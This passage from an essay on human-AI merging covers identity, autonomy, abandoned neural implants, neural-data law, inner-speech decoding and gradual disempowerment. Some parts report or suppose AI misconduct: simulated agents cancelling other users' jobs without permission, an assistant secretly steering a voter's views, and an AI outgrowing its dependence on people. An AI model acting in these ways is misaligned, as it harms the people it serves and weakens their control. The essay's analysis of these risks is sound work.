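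Schneider thinks the view that a person is the pattern of their mind undermines itself. A merge is supposed to make someone vastly more intelligent, which changes the pattern, perhaps so much that the original person no longer exists. And if engineers made two perfect copies of a woman's mind, each would have an equal claim to be her, but they would be two people, so having the right pattern cannot be enough to be her. If a person is instead her living brain, replacing most of it would kill her. Since nobody knows which theory is correct, Schneider warns that someone who merges with AI may be ending her life while believing she is improving it. This warning applies to replacing or transforming much of the brain, and has little force against a small implant that treats paralysis.

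David Chalmers, who co-wrote the paper about Otto, is more optimistic about gradual replacement. In *The Singularity* (2010), he imagines engineers replacing one percent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, nothing biological is left. It is hard to believe that the man dies in the first month or in any later one, and if he survives every step, he survives the whole replacement.

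One could object that the same reasoning seems to prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains someone removes. Perhaps the man fades away instead of dying at a particular moment. Chalmers had already argued in 1995 that consciousness, at least, would not fade. If it did, the man would have only faint experiences halfway through. He would be rational in every other respect but would still insist that colours looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that anyone could be so wrong about his own mind, but someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue may be willing to accept that.

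The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Chalmers' circuits preserve everything the brain did, while a merge with AI is meant to add something new. Suppose each year's upgrade left 98 percent of a person's character and values intact. After 34 years, only about half would remain, since $0.98^{34}\approx0.50$. This would not prove that the person had died, since a woman of fifty may have little in common with herself at sixteen, and we do not usually say that the girl is dead. But nobody designed the changes in her, whereas the direction of the upgrades might depend on an AI.

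If Schneider is right, the identity route could prevent a war between people and AI because the people would no longer exist. Chalmers argues that a person could survive in a new medium, but his argument covers only a replacement that keeps her mind as it was. It doesn't show that she would survive being joined to a separate AI with its own goals.

### Acting on aims one accepts

Whether a person survives a merge is a separate question from whether she still acts for herself, which she might do even after changing a great deal. Another tradition in philosophy approaches the second question by looking at how people relate to their own desires. In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. One wishes he did not want it, while the other is happy to want it. The first is in some sense acting against his own will. On this view, people act for themselves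 when they are moved by desires they accept on reflection.

This view fits many of the cases above. Leggett wholeheartedly accepted her implant, so following its warnings was her own doing. The people who sent Claude's messages and then disowned them were not acting for themselves, even though they pressed send. The Dutch patient chose his stimulated self with a clear head, which is a reason to respect his decision, although many people would have chosen differently. The view also allows AI to suggest new aims. A man who takes up the cello because a chatbot recommended it, and loves it, is no less free than one who got the idea from a friend.

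But an AI could also influence the reflection. The users who adopted false beliefs and never regretted them would presumably have said they accepted those beliefs. If a device could make someone want something, a more advanced one might make her glad she wanted it. The philosopher John Christman accordingly adds that a desire is someone's own only if she would not have resisted the process that produced it had she been paying attention. A voter who learned that her assistant had been secretly working to change her mind would probably object, even if she now agreed with the assistant.

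The identity route could succeed under this standard, because people do not have to keep their old aims or do all their own thinking. But they must be able to find out how the AI has influenced them, and to step back and reject the result. For that, part of their judgement must be free of the AI's influence, and the AI must let them use it. Keeping that part separate gets harder as person and AI come closer to being one agent.

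## Who controls the connection, and whether conflict moves elsewhere

A person coupled to an AI also depends on people outside the pair. A company supplies and updates the connection, a government can regulate it or demand the data it produces, and other people have AI systems of their own. Even if she and her AI never came into conflict, any of them could use the connection against her or cut it off.

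### When the maker runs out of money

Second Sight Medical Products, a Californian company, sold an implant called the Argus II to people blinded by a genetic disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a small processor, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 pixels and passed it to electrodes in the eye. Users saw only rough patches of light and dark, but one of them, Terry Byland, could see the white stripes of a crossing well enough to stay between them. More than 350 people received the implant.

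Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) reports that Second Sight wrote to users in July 2019 to say it would stop making the Argus II but would support it for years to come. In March 2020 the company ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold its equipment, without telling the users. Some found out only when they had a medical problem and nobody at the company answered the phone. Ross Doerr heard the news from his therapist, who had just lost her job. He later struggled to get a dental X-ray because his dentist did not know whether it was safe. When a doctor wanted to check him for a brain tumour, he could not find out whether he could have an MRI scan.

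Barbara Campbell's implant shut down in a New York subway station in 2013, before Second Sight collapsed, and never worked again. After the collapse, users whose equipment broke could get almost no help. One of them, Jeroen Perk, searched user forums for a part to fix his video processor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software*. The company still had a few spare glasses and processors, but nobody could repair the part inside the eye.

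Second Sight's successor, Cortigent, still hopes to sell Orion, an implant for blind people that stimulates the brain directly. *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) reports that Cortigent agreed in August to become part of ClearOne, a former maker of conferencing equipment that still has a stock-market listing but almost no business. Both companies had disclosed substantial doubt about whether they could keep going. They plan to raise $10 million to $15 million, but Koff thinks bringing Orion to market could take ten times as much.

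Other companies have failed in the same way. Rita Leggett lost her epilepsy implant when NeuroVista collapsed. The University of Basel's magazine Uni Nova reports that when Autonomic Technologies ran out of money in late 2019, more than 700 people lost the software that controlled their implants for cluster headaches. One of them, an electrical engineer, managed to keep his own implant working, but most of the others stopped working long ago.

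Implant users still have little legal protection. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that US courts have so far refused to recognise a right to an experimental device after a trial ends, and typically reject claims against the companies that ran the trial. Insurers often will not pay for maintenance because the device is experimental. Research funders and international guidelines increasingly call for a plan for care after the trial, but participants almost always lose access to maintenance anyway. Monash Lens' *Experimental brain implants are on the rise* reports that Australia has no rules on the subject. These gaps affect everyone with a Neuralink implant, since they are all trial participants. Regulatory approval would not solve the problem, because the Argus II was approved and its users still lost support.

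*Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* (2026) proposes that makers of essential implants deposit their source code and trained models with a public trust, which would release them if the maker stopped supporting the device. This would have helped the headache patients, who mainly needed software. It would have done less for someone whose eye implant had a broken part, who would also need technicians, components and a surgeon. Saver and Saver (2026) count abandonment among the main hazards of neural implants, but warn that special rules for these implants could discourage companies from developing them. That would be a serious loss to people with no other treatment. But depositing code costs little, so it should not discourage many companies.

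### What a company can do while it stays in business

A successful company can have more power over its users than a failing one. It can send updates that change how an implant interprets the brain. Suppose a woman with a robotic arm buys two brands of tea equally often. Today she wants brand A, and her brain signal is three times as likely if she wants A as if she wants B. If the software gives the brands equal weight, it puts the probability of A at 75 percent and the arm reaches for A. Now suppose the maker of B pays the company to favour its tea by four to one. The probability that she wants A becomes

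$$\frac{0.2\times3}{0.2\times3+0.8\times1}\approx0.43,$$

and the arm reaches for B. If she likes both brands, she may not notice that anyone interfered. There is no evidence that an implant maker has done this, but search engines and online shops have sold favourable placement for years. The company behind a speech implant could influence its users' words in a similar way, because a language model decides between words that the brain signal leaves uncertain.

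Subscriptions give a company a different kind of power. *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* warns that users could lose control of their own artificial limbs if they could no longer afford the fee. Someone who speaks through an implant would pay almost anything to keep it, whereas people can easily cancel a streaming service that raises its price. To a lesser degree, people also depend on software. A translator who can no longer work well without AI has to accept a higher price, and the users who lost GPT-4o overnight had no say in the decision.

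Companies can also use what they learn about their customers' brains. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), a review by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, cites a 2024 survey of thirty companies that sell devices such as EEG headbands to consumers. Twenty-nine appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits, and 60 percent told customers nothing specific about how they handled the data. The law firm found no major provider that forbids using its devices' results in hiring or insurance decisions. An employer could ask to see how well someone concentrates, and a court could demand the data in a custody dispute.

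The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposes treating companies that hold such data as "information fiduciaries", with a duty of loyalty to their users. A company would then have to act in its users' interests, whatever its terms of service allowed. Legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that this duty would conflict with what a company owes its shareholders. That conflict is real, but it is also the reason for the proposal, since the duty would be unnecessary if users' and shareholders' interests always matched.

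### Reading words that a person has not tried to say

Most speech implants decode words that a person is trying to say aloud. In 2025 Kunz and colleagues reported in *Cell* that implants can also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. They studied four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex. When the participants imagined saying a word, neurons there responded in much the same pattern as when they tried to say it, but more weakly. A decoder turned imagined sentences into text in real time, getting up to 74 percent of the words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

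This would help people who find it tiring to attempt speech, but an implant might also reveal private thoughts. When the researchers asked participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words, the decoder picked up some of the numbers, which participants had not meant to share. When participants thought freely in response to an open question, the decoder produced mostly nonsense.

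Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. For people who want to use inner speech, they added a password. The system began decoding only after the user thought the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98 percent of the time.

Both methods work well against accidents but protect much less against a company or government that controls the software. The electrodes keep recording while the system is locked, so anyone who kept the recordings could run a different decoder on them later.

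Kunz and colleagues found inner speech in the motor cortex, which weakens the case for a proposal in the essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* to limit commercial implants to the brain's motor regions unless the patient agrees to more. The essay assumes that these regions prepare deliberate actions and that private thoughts lie elsewhere. Its other main proposal is more promising. The implant, or a unit worn with it, would decode the signals itself and send out only the resulting commands, so the company would never receive the raw recordings. Users would still have to trust updates, which could change what the device sends.

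### What the law covers

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain data in its constitution, which now covers "brain activity and the information derived from it". Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The company stored his brain recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without a paid licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. It also held that a company needs specific consent to use such data for research, even in anonymous form. The ruling formally settled only Girardi's case, and it concerned a headset that records brain activity without stimulating the brain.

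In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that covers brain data and other data that can reveal a person's mental state, such as eye movements. It asks governments to require explicit consent, and warns against non-medical use by children and against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It is the broadest of these documents, but no government has to follow it.

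The United States has no federal law specifically about neural data. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the main health privacy law does not normally apply to companies that sell devices directly to consumers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the law it enforces gives people no right to see or delete their data. A bill called the MIND Act would tell the commission to study the subject and would set a common definition of neural data. By May 2026 it had not advanced, and the firm did not expect it to in an election year. Several states have passed laws of their own:

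| State | What the law does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Requires consent to process data from the brain or other nerves | Data that nobody uses, or means to use, to identify a person |
| California (2024) | Lets people limit some uses of the same kinds of data | Consent in advance |
| Montana (2025) | Requires consent to collect such data and again to share it | Physical signs of brain activity, such as wider pupils |
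| Connecticut (2025) | Requires consent to process data from the brain and spinal cord | Signals from other nerves, such as those in the wrist |
| Vermont (2026) | Recognises rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised interference with the brain | Any means of enforcement |

These definitions matter because Meta already sells a wristband that detects the signals for a hand movement before the hand visibly moves. Its users may have rights over those signals in one state but not in another. Most of the state laws also cover only data, not what a device may write to the brain, and none of them requires a company to keep an implant working. A year of conversations with a chatbot may reveal far more about someone's opinions than an EEG headband could, but those conversations do not count as neural data.

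### Whether a government could rule through implants

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argues that brain-computer interfaces could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators are vulnerable because they cannot see who secretly opposes them. If everyone had an implant, the state could detect disloyal thoughts, and could stimulate the brain to punish them or to produce loyalty. Democracies would still collapse from time to time, but a dictatorship with this technology would never fall, so over the centuries more and more of the world would come under such regimes.

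Rafferty estimates the chance of a lasting global dictatorship of this kind within a hundred years by multiplying five guesses. They are a 70 percent chance that the technology becomes available and popular, 30 percent that some governments use it for control, 5 percent that such rule spreads worldwide, 90 percent that it reaches everyone, and 90 percent that it lasts indefinitely:

$$0.7\times0.3\times0.05\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.0085.$$

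The total is a little under 1 percent, and less cautious guesses give about 5 percent. The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the chance of developing the technology were 10 percent instead of 70, the total would fall to about 0.1 percent.

Carl Shulman, replying to the post, thought 70 percent was too high. He expects AGI to arrive before machines that can reliably read and control minds, because experiments on living brains are slow and difficult. He pointed out that free societies could use the same technology to protect themselves. For example, soldiers might swear to defend the constitution while an implant open to public inspection confirmed that they meant it. Another reader noted that the danger requires cheap implants that both read and write, which regulators could restrict to medical use. People might also learn to think about dissent in ways the device did not punish.

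These are good reasons to think total control through implants is a long way off. Kunz and colleagues needed willing participants to train their decoders, and even then could not follow free thought. But a government might not need accurate mind-reading to frighten people. If citizens believed a headband could detect disloyalty, many would be careful what they thought while wearing it. A dictator with an army of obedient AI systems, the concentration of power Friederich fears, might not need people's loyalty, and so would have little use for implants.

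### Pair against pair

Even if governments and companies behaved well and everyone had an AI that served them faithfully, people would still want incompatible things. Musk hopes that billions of human-AI pairs will decide about the future together, but an AI's loyalty to its own person does not help the pairs agree with one another.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a small version of this problem. They tested up to five leading models in 77 simulated scenarios where several people needed the same limited resource. In one set, 4 to 16 researchers shared an AI computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In others, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, programmers wanted their changes in the same software release, or a group shared a food order or a holiday booking. Either each person had their own agent, which could message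 the other agents, or a single agent served everyone.

Separate agents usually produced worse results for the group than a single agent did. With the shared computing budget, a single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while teams of separate agents achieved 30 percent. In the group orders and bookings, the single agent was about twice as likely to honour a particular request, such as one person wanting only a side dish.

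As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents running GPT-5.6-sol that ever did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. Agents running some models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, although agents running Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high group score could hide unfair treatment of some members. In the group orders, agents nearly always passed on a request before someone placed the order, but the agent that placed it had the message in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time.

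Better procedures removed much of the gap. In the clinic, three instructions about booking and acting on information raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent success, while the single agent scored 84.3 percent without them. In the group orders, blocking the purchase until an agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun without the block. This suggests that poor coordination caused many of the failures and that the users' aims could be reconciled.

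The study did not test people closely coupled to AI. Its simulated users gave instructions and left the rest to their agents, whereas real people could phone one another and settle the matter. But people have less time to do that as AI systems make more decisions at their own speed. The scenarios also allowed reasonable compromises, and the researchers could impose rules on everyone. Rival companies or armies would have more at stake and might refuse common rules. They could all rely on one AI, as in the more successful simulations, but whoever controlled it would then have enormous power.

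### Who gets the better machine

Musk's balance of power also requires the human-AI pairs to be about equally strong. In correspondence chess, where players have similar programs, nearly every game is now a draw. If only a few players could afford the best program, they would presumably win much more often, however well the others played.

Access to neurotechnology is already unequal. *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, which draws on interviews with patients and research participants, reports that continued care in the United States depends on a person's insurance and on whether a local doctor can provide it. A public health service could offer everyone the same implant, as many do with cochlear implants for deaf people. But the implant would only provide the connection, and a rich person could connect it to a thousand times as much computing power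 as a poor person could. The more of the thinking the AI does, the more the human-AI pair's strength depends on money. Russell's worry about second-class citizens would then apply to people with cheap AI as well as to those who refuse an implant.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose control of their future even if no AI ever rebelled. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they tend to keep people reasonably well off. For more than a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to workers. People have money to spend mainly because someone needs their work.

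If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. Wages would shrink, and people would have less influence as customers. A government that depended mainly on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. A general strike would soon force a government to negotiate if 80 of every 100 dollars in tax came from people's wages and spending, but the government could wait if only 5 dollars did.

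Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, but companies enriched by AI could spend heavily to defeat those laws and change public opinion. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer influence the economy's direction. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford the basics. Making each AI do what its owner wants would not prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition between the owners.

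Coupling would not prevent it either, unless the human half of a pair contributed something employers needed. People without work could live on shares in AI companies or on payments from the state, but they would depend on governments to keep protecting those shares and making those payments. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual dependence failed when the AI learned to run its own power stations. It would fail in much the same way here, except that people's own institutions, rather than the AI, would no longer need them.

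In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out resistance. The account includes feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, and shows a society drifting into disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people organised against technologies they feared and changed how others used them. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the technology is fully developed.

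Kulveit and colleagues explain why they think resistance could fail, but Jedlička is right that people would probably fight back while they still had the power. That makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not make the outcome safe. A country that limited AI to protect its workers might fall behind one that did not, and the social conflict Jedlička expects could itself do great harm.

Another objection is that governments have reasons to serve people besides needing their work. Retired people receive pensions, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its large income from oil, so rights and institutions can evidently survive when a government has other sources of money. But retired people vote, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Its soldiers, judges and tax officials are also still human, and they could refuse to work for a government that ignored everyone else.
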